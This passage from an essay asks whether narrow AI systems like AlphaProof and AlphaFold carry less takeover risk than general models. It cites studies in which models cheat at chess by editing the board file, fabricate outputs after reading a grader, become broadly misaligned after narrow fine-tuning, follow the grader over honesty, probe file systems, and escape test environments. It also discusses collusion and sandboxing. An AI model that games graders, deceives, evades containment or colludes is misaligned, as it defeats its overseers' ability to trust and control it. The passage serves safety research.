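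AlphaProof is better protected than the evolved circuit. It can't rewire its chips, and digital hardware suppresses small electrical disturbances so that the same program normally gives the same result. But if a tactic has to finish within a time limit, the machine's speed can decide whether it succeeds, even though speed isn't part of Lean's rules. This would be dangerous only if a prover could affect the machine's speed in a way that also improved its score. The evolved circuit is a reason to check for ways a prover could do this, but it isn't evidence that one has.

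### Playing chess and changing the board

Chess allows a direct comparison between a confined system and an unconfined one. Leela is the confined system. Its network scores every pair of squares between which a piece might move, and software then sets the probability of each illegal move to zero. Even when Leela is losing, it has no output that would illegally add a queen to the board.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues gave language models access to a computer terminal and told them to win against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. A file on the computer held the current position, so a model could overwrite the file with a winning position instead of playing.

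TIME reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games in the study and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

The behaviour also appears outside chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave newer models eight tasks with a tempting shortcut, and every model took the shortcut at least sometimes in most of them. In one task, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but the file for one article was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary for the empty file. Telling models not to use a particular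 shortcut made them use it much less, but some still did. The researchers designed these tasks to invite cheating, so the rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use.

The language models had a terminal and knew about files and programs. Leela had no terminal and no such knowledge, so the chess comparison does not show that narrow knowledge was what kept it from cheating.

| | Can only make legal moves | Has a terminal |
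|---|---|---|
| Knows only chess | Leela: cannot alter the position | Neither study covers this case |
| Also knows about computers | A language model behind the same filter could not alter it either | o1-preview: tried in 37% of games |

The left-hand column needs no experiment, because a filter that allows only legal moves works regardless of what the player knows. The restricted interface is enough to explain Leela's behaviour in these games. Only the upper right-hand cell would show what narrow knowledge adds to the effect of the interface. Connecting Leela to a terminal would reveal little about this, because its network outputs chess moves and can't write commands.

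A better test would be to train a chess network from scratch with one additional output that edits the board. If the edits led to wins during training, the network would probably learn to use them without any knowledge of computers, just as the evolutionary algorithm learned to use radio signals. Narrow knowledge should protect much better against shortcuts that never appeared in training. A language model can recognise the purpose of an unfamiliar file from its name and contents, but a network that has seen only chess positions cannot.

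## Experiments on post-training and the breadth of a model

Leela's network is narrow because its training included nothing but chess. Developers now often build specialised systems differently, by taking a general-purpose model and post-training it on the task they care about. Post-training is any training after the first large run. Users may never ask the resulting system to do anything else, but it keeps most of the general model's knowledge of people and computers. Experiments show that post-training can also change how the model behaves on subjects unrelated to the task.

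### Narrow training on a broad model

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found the best-known example in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model's answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming also changed. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

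On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. An open model from Alibaba showed the same effect more weakly. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The second control is more informative because the code was the same in both cases. The model apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would give people bad code without warning them.

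Other kinds of narrow training also have effects that spread. The essay describes a later experiment in which a model trained to use nineteenth-century bird names began to express nineteenth-century views about women. Good behaviour can spread too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small share of conversations testing traits such as truthfulness to a model's normal reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of reward hacking and deception.

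However, bad behaviour doesn't always spread this far. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to their essay, the resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

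The essay suggests that Hacker Opus may have treated cheating as a way to pass its training, much as GPT-4o could treat insecure code as a class assignment, so neither model had to see itself as a villain. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Developers can't yet reliably predict how far the effects of narrow training will spread, and can't assume that a model trained on one task will change only on that task.

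### Why the effect needs broad knowledge

Training GPT-4o on insecure code changed which character it was likely to imitate, out of the many it could already imitate. The code taught it nothing about history or medicine. A model must already know who Hitler was to name him as its favourite historical figure.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) provides some direct evidence that the original model matters. Models' internal activity on test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how misaligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity on training examples and on unrelated questions, and the two shifts overlapped considerably. A change learned from narrow examples seems to affect parts of the network that the model also uses for other subjects.

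AlphaFold only predicts protein structures. If somebody fine-tuned it on deliberately wrong structures, its predictions would get worse, perhaps for many kinds of protein, but it would not start giving people dangerous advice.

None of these experiments tested a truly narrow model, and it isn't obvious how to test one, because emergent misalignment is usually measured with questions in English. A feasible test would be to train a language model from scratch on code without comments or other ordinary language, then fine-tune it on insecure code. If the effect depends on broad knowledge, the harmful behavior should be limited to programming. The model might still learn to sabotage programs in ways that the examples never showed, which would be relevant to systems like AlphaProof that write proofs as code.

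### Leaving knowledge out

Since narrow training doesn't remove broad knowledge, a developer who wants a narrow model has to keep that knowledge out from the start or remove it later. O'Brien and colleagues tried the first approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. The models lacked much of the filtered knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

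The filtering was also hard to undo. The models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times more than earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. But the models could still understand and use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool.

These models were still general, because the researchers removed one subject and kept the rest. Making a narrow prover this way would require removing nearly everything except mathematics. Knowledge of computers and people would be harder to filter than knowledge of biological weapons, since it appears in almost every kind of text, including mathematical discussions and comments in code.

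Too much filtering could also make the task harder to learn. Suppose a network has to report whether six particular bits, each 0 or 1, contain an odd number of 1s. Any five of the bits give no hint about the answer, so the network gets little guidance until it has nearly solved the whole problem. The task is much easier if training also includes the same question about the first three bits and about the last three. The network can learn those two skills separately, and the full answer is "odd" when exactly one of the two groups has an odd number of 1s.

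In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and colleagues used artificial problems of this kind and found that networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of problems to learn one narrow skill, because the easier skills served as steps toward it. This makes it harder to build a strong specialist from specialist data alone, but the wider range need not include problems about people or computers. A prover may need to learn a lot of easier mathematics before it can do hard mathematics, and it would still be just as narrow for the purposes of takeover risk.

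The alternative is to extract one skill from a general model. A developer can prune the model by deleting the parts that the skill doesn't need, or distil it by training a smaller model to copy its outputs on the chosen task. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often aren't confined to separate parts that a developer can delete, so pruning can damage the wanted skill or leave unwanted ones behind. Pruning still worked better than distillation in some of their tests. They also tried adding a penalty during training to move the wanted skill into parts that will survive pruning, while the model unlearns other skills.

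It is harder to verify that unwanted knowledge is absent from a pruned model than from one that never learned it. If a pruned model stops answering questions about hacking, the knowledge may be gone, or it may remain but no longer appear in answers to those questions. Bengio and colleagues propose training a narrow system on data generated by a safe general one. This would make the narrow system easier to verify, because the developer can inspect the data and start with an untrained network.

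### How a narrow system becomes broader

A narrow system can also become broader, usually because each change makes it more useful. The first change is often the choice of starting point. A developer who wants a better prover may begin with a pretrained language model, as DeepMind did on a small scale with AlphaProof. The prover then has knowledge from outside its domain before reinforcement learning begins.

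Pretraining also affects which behaviours later training can strengthen. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning amplifies behaviour that the model already shows. A model trained on thousands of stories about cheating has more cheating behaviour for reinforcement learning to amplify than one trained only on proofs.

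A natural-language interface makes the system broader still. Mathematicians would rather describe a problem in English than write it in Lean, but a prover that understands them has to learn something about people and what they want. If it also answers in English, it can influence readers in ways that a list of Lean tactics can't. If the developers train it on users' ratings, its reward no longer depends only on Lean. A separate translator, like the ones DeepMind used for AlphaProof, avoids most of these effects.

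### How reinforcement learning spreads a trait

Reinforcement learning can spread traits that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how this happens. Let $s(x,a)$ measure how strongly a response $a$ to a prompt $x$ shows some trait, and let $T_t$ be the average of $s$ over the model's responses at training step $t$. One step of training makes some responses more likely and others less likely:

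$$\omega_t(x,a)=\frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

The average of $\omega_t$ is 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1 after the step. The change in the trait is therefore

$$\Delta T_t=\mathbb{E}[\omega_t s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\text{Cov}(\omega_t,s)$$

where both averages are over the model's responses before the step. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second term for traits that can change while the response stays the same, such as patterns in the network's internal activity. That term is zero for anything a reader can see in the response itself.

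Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task mention the grader, and these attempts score better than average, so a round of training makes them 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.05, so their share rises from 10% to 15%, even though the reward never measured whether an attempt mentioned the grader. If no attempts had mentioned it, the covariance would have been zero, and this round could not have made such mentions more common, however useful they were.

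Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, and its reward depended only on whether its own answer was right. After 100 rounds of training, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely matched this change.

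In this case, reinforcement learning on a single simple task was enough to spread a bad habit. But the prompts contained a shortcut that the model could read. AlphaProof receives only a proof position, which doesn't include anyone's opinion about the answer.

### One environment or many

In reinforcement learning, an environment is a setting in which a system acts and earns rewards. AlphaZero-style systems train in one or a few environments, while companies now train general-purpose models in many. The number of environments could affect whether a model learns the tasks themselves or learns to think about whoever grades them.

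Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has proposed a "behavioral selection model" of this process. In this model, a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to select the pattern, and patterns that were more likely at the start have an advantage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes such arguments quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

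*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post that van der Weij read in draft, uses a simpler model that shows how this kind of prediction can arise. In each environment, a share $p$ of the model's attempts involve reasoning about how to get reward. Those attempts earn $r_G$ on average, and the others, which rely on skills specific to the environment, earn $r_L$. The expected reward is

$$J=p\,r_G+(1-p)\,r_L$$

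If $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log odds of reasoning about reward, and training moves $z$ in whichever direction raises $J$, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt}\propto p(1-p)(r_G-r_L)$$

Reasoning about reward spreads as long as it earns more reward than the local skill. However, if its share $p$ starts at 0.001, the factor $p(1-p)$ is also about 0.001, so it spreads very slowly at first. Meanwhile, the local skill gets 99.9% of the practice and may come to earn as much reward. Within one environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts with an advantage that the local skill is slow to close, or if the model improves at it much faster than at the local skill.

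With many environments, it also matters how well practice in one carries over to the others. Suppose a developer can afford $K$ practice attempts and divides them equally among $n$ environments. If practice in one environment is worth a fraction $c$ as much in any other, the useful practice for each environment is

$$\frac{K}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)c\bigr]$$

For $n=1$ this equals $K$ whatever $c$ is, so a strategy gains nothing from being general. For 1,000 environments, a local trick with $c=0$ gets $K/1000$, while a strategy with $c=0.5$ gets about $K/2$, or 500 times as much. If the total amount of training stays the same, local tricks get less practice as the variety of environments increases.

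In the *Physics of RL* simulations, which used up to 10,000 environments, a greater variety of environments also favoured reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments were needed before it became dominant. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other.

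One commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and is not reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every useful general skill, including the ones developers want. Whether it also favours reasoning about the grader depends on how often that reasoning helps, and well-designed graders should make it help less.

This mathematics is reassuring for a system that trains in one environment. All of AlphaProof's practice statements used the same rules and the same checker. Strategies that work across those statements are mostly mathematical, such as trying induction or leaving the algebra to a powerful tactic. An exploit of a flaw in the software around Lean could also work across many statements, as one apparently did for DeepSeek's small prover. But with only one grader, a fixed habit can exploit the flaw as well as reasoning about graders could. Such reasoning is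 most useful when graders differ and a model has to work out what each one rewards.

Training in a single environment should therefore produce specialised cheating more often than a general pursuit of reward. This is only a tendency, and Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows that training on one task can still teach a broad model a bad habit. Nobody has tested the prediction by training otherwise identical provers, some in one environment and others in many.

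### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence that reinforcement learning can make a real model seek reward. A model that tries to satisfy its developers and one that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the same behavior satisfies both. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that put these two aims in conflict.

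Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. Putting the descriptions in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. If the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction of the preferences attributed to the grader, the model is following its grader.

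The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

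The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents corrupted an honest model. The bigger change was that the model became honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. This suggests that its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, and so might disappear if it believed that nobody was grading.

The trend was similar on 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described preferences about harmless matters such as quotation mark style. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. When two authorities other than the grader conflicted, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so the training had not simply made the model easier to influence. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat raised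 the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The experiment compared more reinforcement learning with less, not varied training with uniform training, so it doesn't test Apollo Research's prediction about variety. Its result also may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, to produce the effect, but one small project can't settle that.

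Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. AlphaFold can't do this, and it can't learn what a grader rewards from documents because it can't read text. AlphaProof could do it only if it had kept some idea of graders from its early training on text. A prover built from a full language model would start with such an idea, even if all its later training were in Lean.

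### Adding back what the developers left out

Someone can also widen a narrow system by fine-tuning it on data that its developers excluded. Studies of genome models such as Evo 2, whose developers left certain viruses out of the training data, have found that further training can restore part of the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports a more hopeful result for language models, but a determined developer could train for longer than O'Brien and colleagues did.

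The knowledge missing from a genome model has the same form as everything else the model has learned, since a virus's genome is another sequence of letters. Anyone can also train AlphaFold 2 further, but the data format it accepts cannot represent facts about off switches, and more data in that format would teach it little about computers or people. To add such knowledge, an engineer would have to replace its inputs, its outputs and most of the network between them, and it would be easier to start with a language model. A prover whose network already takes in and produces text lacks this protection, because it can accept English without any change to its design.

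## Narrow systems connected to tools and general agents

Engineers can widen a narrow system's scope without changing its network by connecting it to other software. They can give the system tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, or they can make it a tool that a general-purpose agent calls whenever it needs a proof or a protein structure. New tools let a theorem prover take actions that it couldn't take before. When an agent calls the prover, the prover does the same work as before, but the agent decides what to use the proofs for.

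### Provers with tools

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that the Chinese company ByteDance trained to prove theorems in Lean with three tools. One tool has Lean check a lemma, a smaller theorem used to prove the main one, and stores it if it passes. Another searches Mathlib for theorems close in meaning to a query. The third runs Python scripts that the model writes, for example to test a claim on many numbers before trying to prove it. The model can make up to 28 tool calls per attempt, and its reward is 1 if Lean accepts the complete proof and −1 if not.

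These tools differ a lot in what they add. The first adds nothing new, because AlphaProof also works by sending text to Lean. The search tool covers one fixed version of Mathlib and can return only mathematics. Python, however, is a general programming language, so a script can open files or contact other computers unless something blocks it. A developer who adds Python so that a prover can check equations also makes these other actions possible, and has to block them with a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs.

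Python also gives the model computing time, since a few lines of code can do millions of multiplications. The ByteDance model's reward did not penalize tool calls, so the model could have learned to make extra calls to get more computation, much as the Sokoban agent walked in circles. Instead, its average number of calls fell from about 15 to 10 during training, while the share of training problems it solved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Each attempt had room for only 64,000 tokens, so wasted calls probably kept the model from finishing some proofs. The result is mildly reassuring, but it may depend on the token limit.

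Separate software sets how much computing each problem gets. When the model can't prove a lemma, the software breaks it into smaller ones and tries again. The system solved some PutnamBench problems only in the 53rd hour of search. In both this system and AlphaProof, failure leads to more computing time, but the reward covers only a single attempt.

A second model in the same system, the sketch model, has a less confined objective. It turns a proof in ordinary language into a list of lemmas, with Lean code showing that they would establish the theorem. Lean can check that code, but it can't tell whether the lemmas make the problem any easier, so a language model judges them. The reward is

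$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N\ge 3,\ S_{\text{Lean}}\ge 0\ \text{and}\ S_{\text{judge}}\ge 0.7\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of lemmas, $S_{\text{Lean}}$ is the result of Lean's check and $S_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's score. The system rejects a sketch if its natural-language prover finds that any lemma is false. But a false lemma that looks true would get full credit, so training could favour sketches that convince the judge over sketches that help the prover.

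### Learning one tool and recovering the rest

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a specialised prover learns to use a single tool. The prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, was built from Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model that scored 89.4% on a test of writing valid requests to many kinds of software. After training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, the prover scored close to zero on the same test, even when researchers explicitly told it to use tools.

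The prover seemed to have become narrow, at least in this respect. Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned it on just 100 examples of searching Mathlib while proving a theorem. The examples contained no general-purpose software, but the prover's score on the general test rose to 83.8%, so the earlier training had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

The test measures whether a model can write a request, not what it would use the tools for, and the prover can't use a tool that nobody has connected. Still, a very small amount of further training, all of it in mathematics, restored Goedel-Prover's ability to use tools, so its earlier inability was not a lasting reason to call it safe. A prover trained from scratch on proofs would presumably have no tool-use skill to recover.

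### Who chooses the goals

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini agents call AlphaProof as a tool, shows how general agents and a narrow system can divide the work. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) includes the record of a run on a problem from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem involves two lists of whole numbers. The first contains those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and the second contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The problem is to determine whether the sums of a number from the first list and a number from the second make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts.

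A person supplied the question in Lean, with gaps for the answer and the proof. Gemini filled in the answer "no" and wrote an outline with four missing pieces. AlphaProof proved three of them in about ten minutes and failed on the fourth. Gemini identified that piece as too large and split it up, using the fact that some powers of 3 come very close to powers of 4. On the second call, AlphaProof proved all the remaining pieces in under three minutes.

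AlphaProof chose only the tactics. For each formal statement it received, it returned a proof or a disproof, or reported that it had failed. Gemini chose which statements to send and what to do after a failure.

Other agents do without a specialised prover and use Lean only to check their work. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built entirely from general-purpose language models. The agent first tries to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, it writes a plan in ordinary language, turns the plan into lemmas, and has a language model review whether the lemmas make real progress. It may also propose lemmas that the current plan doesn't need, in case they help later.

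Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, start one stage earlier, with a theorem and proof in ordinary language. One agent translates the theorem into Lean, and the translation then stays fixed while other agents work on the proof. These agents can split a claim $P$ into smaller claims $C_1,\dots,C_n$ only after Lean has accepted a proof that

$$C_1\land C_2\land\dots\land C_n\;\Rightarrow\;P$$

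so the smaller claims together really do establish $P$. Within that rule they have a lot of freedom. Where the original argument sets a number to the larger of $A$ and $B$, for instance, an agent may choose $A+B+1$ because the later inequalities become easier. The agents also prove some lemmas that the final proof never uses.

| System | Source of the main theorem | What chooses the intermediate goals | Role of the narrow part |
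|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof alone | Training software or a user | AlphaProof, through its tactics | Finds the whole proof |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Usually a mathematician | Gemini | AlphaProof attempts each piece |
| LEAP | A user, in Lean | A general-purpose model | Lean checks proofs |
| Turing Agent | A user, in ordinary language | General-purpose models | Lean checks proofs |

People choose the main goal in nearly all of this work, though Gemini also wrote the formal statements for one set of 492 open questions about number sequences. The choice of intermediate goals matters more for power-seeking, because instrumental convergence is about those goals. In the three combined systems, a general model chooses them, which makes it the component of concern.

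Turing Agent's rule keeps the intermediate claims mathematical, which is a real protection, but it doesn't cover what an agent does while looking for a proof, such as which files it opens.

A general agent could call AlphaFold in much the same way. It would pick a protein, receive a structure and decide what to do next. But biology has no equivalent of Lean's check that a smaller goal serves the larger one, so someone would have to judge whether the agent had a good reason to ask about that protein.

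### A prover widened in four steps

The argument that a prover is safe requires that its objective, knowledge, outputs and access to computing time all stay within mathematics. Suppose an engineer wants to solve the Erdős problem about sums, and starts with a prover trained from scratch on formal proofs. A filter allows only a fixed list of mathematical tactics, and separate software sets the time limit. This prover meets all four conditions about as well as a useful system can. AlphaProof meets them slightly less well because its early training included text and it uses Lean code.

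The engineer then gives the prover file access so that it can save its lemmas. The condition on outputs is lost, because the prover's files remain after the proof is finished and other programs may read them. If the prover can change the file that sets the time limit, the condition on computing time is lost as well. A command shell, which can start other programs, has the same effect. The agent in *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of open questions about number sequences, has such a shell and a tool that reports its remaining time and token budget.

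A prover that knows only mathematics wouldn't understand what most files are for, though reinforcement learning could still strengthen an odd habit that happened to raise its score. General-purpose models do understand files, and in *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave such models tools for searching, editing and running Lean, then tested them on Erdős problems in an environment with no internet access and no existing solutions. The researchers saw the model try to explore the computer's file system through the tool that runs Lean code. They responded by telling the model that it was isolated and having a second language model steer it back to mathematics between attempts. They said they were concerned about wasting their computing budget.

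Looking through files is very different from seeking power, and the model may just have been searching for something useful. But its search confirms that, as Lean's design suggests, a Lean interface doesn't confine a model that knows what a file system is.

Next the engineer adds web search, and the system no longer meets the condition on knowledge. The prover can't use the web until it can read, so the engineer has to replace its network with a language model or connect one to it. The language model brings most of the knowledge about people and computers with it, before any search is run. Searching then adds information the model lacks, perhaps including descriptions of systems like itself. Each query also goes to somebody else's computer, which further weakens the condition on outputs.

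An agent that searches only mathematical statements could keep much of the benefit of web access. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.4 that consults a search engine for about 13.6 million mathematical statements before it searches the wider web. When the agent solved an algebra problem posed in 2014, the mathematical search engine led it to the key earlier result. A developer could remove access to the wider web and measure how many proofs the agent can no longer find. The agent would still need to read English, but it wouldn't have a constant supply of new facts about the world.

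Finally, the engineer puts a general planner in charge and asks it to settle the problem by Friday. The condition on the objective no longer holds. The prover's own reward may be unchanged, but the combined system chooses its actions to satisfy a request about the world, and the deadline gives it a reason to keep running until then. If the planner can also start more copies of the prover, the system can get more computing time through its own actions.

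The planner could instead call the original prover, with its filter and its purely mathematical training. That prover would still meet all four conditions, but the system around it might meet none. An assessment of AlphaProof therefore does not cover AlphaProof Nexus, even though AlphaProof is identical in both.

### Whether bounded parts make a bounded whole

AlphaProof Nexus fits Drexler's description of bounded services quite well. A mathematician sets the theorem, each call to AlphaProof ends with a definite result, and in the Erdős experiments the search stopped after 3,000 rounds if it had found no proof.

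Carlsmith points out that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act as "a quite general and agentic system". None of the systems needs to be a planner. One might find flaws in software, another write persuasive messages and a third trade shares. If a further program passed results between them in pursuit of a goal, the narrow scope of each system would not limit what they could do together.

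He is right that a system built from safe parts isn't necessarily safe. But its breadth has to come from its components, and in AlphaProof Nexus it comes from Gemini. If an engineer linked AlphaFold, AlphaProof and a chess engine with fixed software, the resulting system would cover proteins, proofs and chess but contain very little information about off switches. A combination becomes dangerous when the coordinator has broad knowledge or the parts together supply skills like hacking and persuasion, and protein predictors and theorem provers provide little of either.

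Drexler's bounds also hold better where something can check the work. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that, on problems their agent failed to solve, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that merely restated the theorem, even when told not to. Lean did not count the result as a proof, so this only wasted time. Without such a checker, a service could pass on an equally empty result, and the next service might build on it.

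Bengio and colleagues also worry that AI systems might collude without being programmed to. If two systems could each reach their goals more easily by cooperating in ways that harm people, it would be rational for both to cooperate. They think this may happen most naturally between copies of one system, or between a system and its improved successors, because these are likely to share goals.

Collusion of this kind requires each system to have a goal that cooperation would serve, some representation of the other system, and a way to communicate. AlphaFold lacks the first two. The agents in AlphaProof Nexus can communicate through a shared store of earlier attempts and, as *OEIS Open* describes, a shared store of AlphaProof's results. AlphaProof records what it proved, disproved or failed to settle, while the Gemini agents leave each other plans in ordinary language, which could convey almost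 anything. If collusion arose in a system like this, the messages between the general models would be the obvious place to look for it.

They propose limiting a narrow agent's actions to its own domain, such as driving a car or running a robot that tests possible drugs. This works well for a prover whose filter lists every permitted tactic. It works less well once the prover can run Python, because a script written for mathematics has the same access to the computer as any other script. The domain itself may also be dangerous, since a robot restricted to chemistry can still make a poison. This may be why Bengio and colleagues also suggest having a trustworthy predictor check each proposed action.

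Developers can keep a prover's tools separate from the software that checks its proofs. In the procedure that Moalla and colleagues use, only the text of the finished proof leaves the prover's workspace. Separate software compiles it in a fresh sandbox with no network connection, then compares it with a copy of the theorem that the prover can't access. Even a prover with a command shell couldn't mark its own work as correct without breaking out of its workspace. This blocks the main route to reward tampering for a prover, but it doesn't limit what else the prover does with the shell.

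### Harm through someone else's hands

A tool that designs proteins or predicts how a mutation would change a virus can help cause a disaster without having any goals. The four conditions do not protect against this, because they concern what a system would do by itself, and here whoever uses the tool makes the harmful decisions.

That user might be a person or a power-seeking agent. A general agent that plans and persuades well but is poor at molecular biology could get the missing skill immediately by calling a design tool. The tool would give this agent the same output it would give a vaccine researcher, because it has no information about who is using it or why.

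A general-purpose model can, at least sometimes, recognise and refuse a request for help with a weapon. AlphaFold can't, because its input is only a sequence, so any safeguard has to come from outside the model. A company that runs a tool on its own servers can check who its users are and limit how much they use it, as Google DeepMind did with its daily limit on AlphaFold 3 predictions. Nobody can enforce such limits on a tool like AlphaFold 2, which anyone can download and run.

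The International AI Safety Report 2026 reports that 23% of leading biological AI tools have high potential for misuse. This figure shows why a developer can't call a narrow system safe after assessing only the risk that the system itself goes wrong. It describes what the tools could help someone do, not how often they have been used in attacks, and it covers only leading tools. It has no bearing on whether such tools would seek power.

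The same reasoning applies much more weakly to theorem provers. A proof about sums of whole numbers gives an agent little power over anyone, and most of what AlphaProof can do is similar. The risk depends on how useful a system's outputs are to someone with bad intentions, which can differ enormously between two equally narrow systems.

### Comparing incident records

General agents have already escaped their developers' containment. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. Any lack of similar reports about chess engines and protein predictors does not necessarily count in favour of narrow systems.

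A lack of reported escapes by narrow systems would be weak evidence that narrow scope makes them safe. A chess engine limited to legal moves would have a clean record regardless of its knowledge or goals. Developers also look much harder for escapes by general agents than for odd behaviour by a structure predictor. If a prover did something strange to the computer it ran on, an engineer might well record it as a software bug and never publish it.

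If an agent used a narrow biological tool to do harm, people reporting the incident would probably attribute it to the agent or the person who ran the agent, so the tool's own record would not show its role.

A direct test would be more informative than counting incidents. Researchers could run several provers on identical isolated machines, leave Lean's file access open, and log every attempt to use it for something other than the proof. Some provers would be trained only on formal mathematics, and others would be general-purpose models like those in the *h1* experiments. Since all of them would have the same access, a large difference between the two groups' logs would be evidence about how a prover's knowledge affects its behavior.

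## Whether specialised systems can replace general ones

A theorem prover that would never seek power still makes a takeover less likely only if it replaces something more dangerous. Mathematicians might use it for work they would otherwise give to a general-purpose model, or its success might persuade companies to build fewer general models. The second effect would reduce the risk far more but is much harder to achieve, because companies also build general models to write software and do office work. Both effects depend on narrow systems being good enough that people are willing to give up general ones.

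### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the specialised systems were ahead. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points at the IMO, enough for a silver medal. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that a version of Gemini scored 35 points the next year, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, without tools and within the students' time limit. Three former medallists graded an OpenAI model's work and gave it the same score.

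Google did give Gemini some special preparation, training it by reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving and supplying a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%. OpenAI did less tailoring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The company described its model as a general reasoner that it had not trained for the contest, and one of its researchers said the same reinforcement-learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. This matters for safety because the kind of training that made OpenAI's model strong at mathematics also produces general agents.

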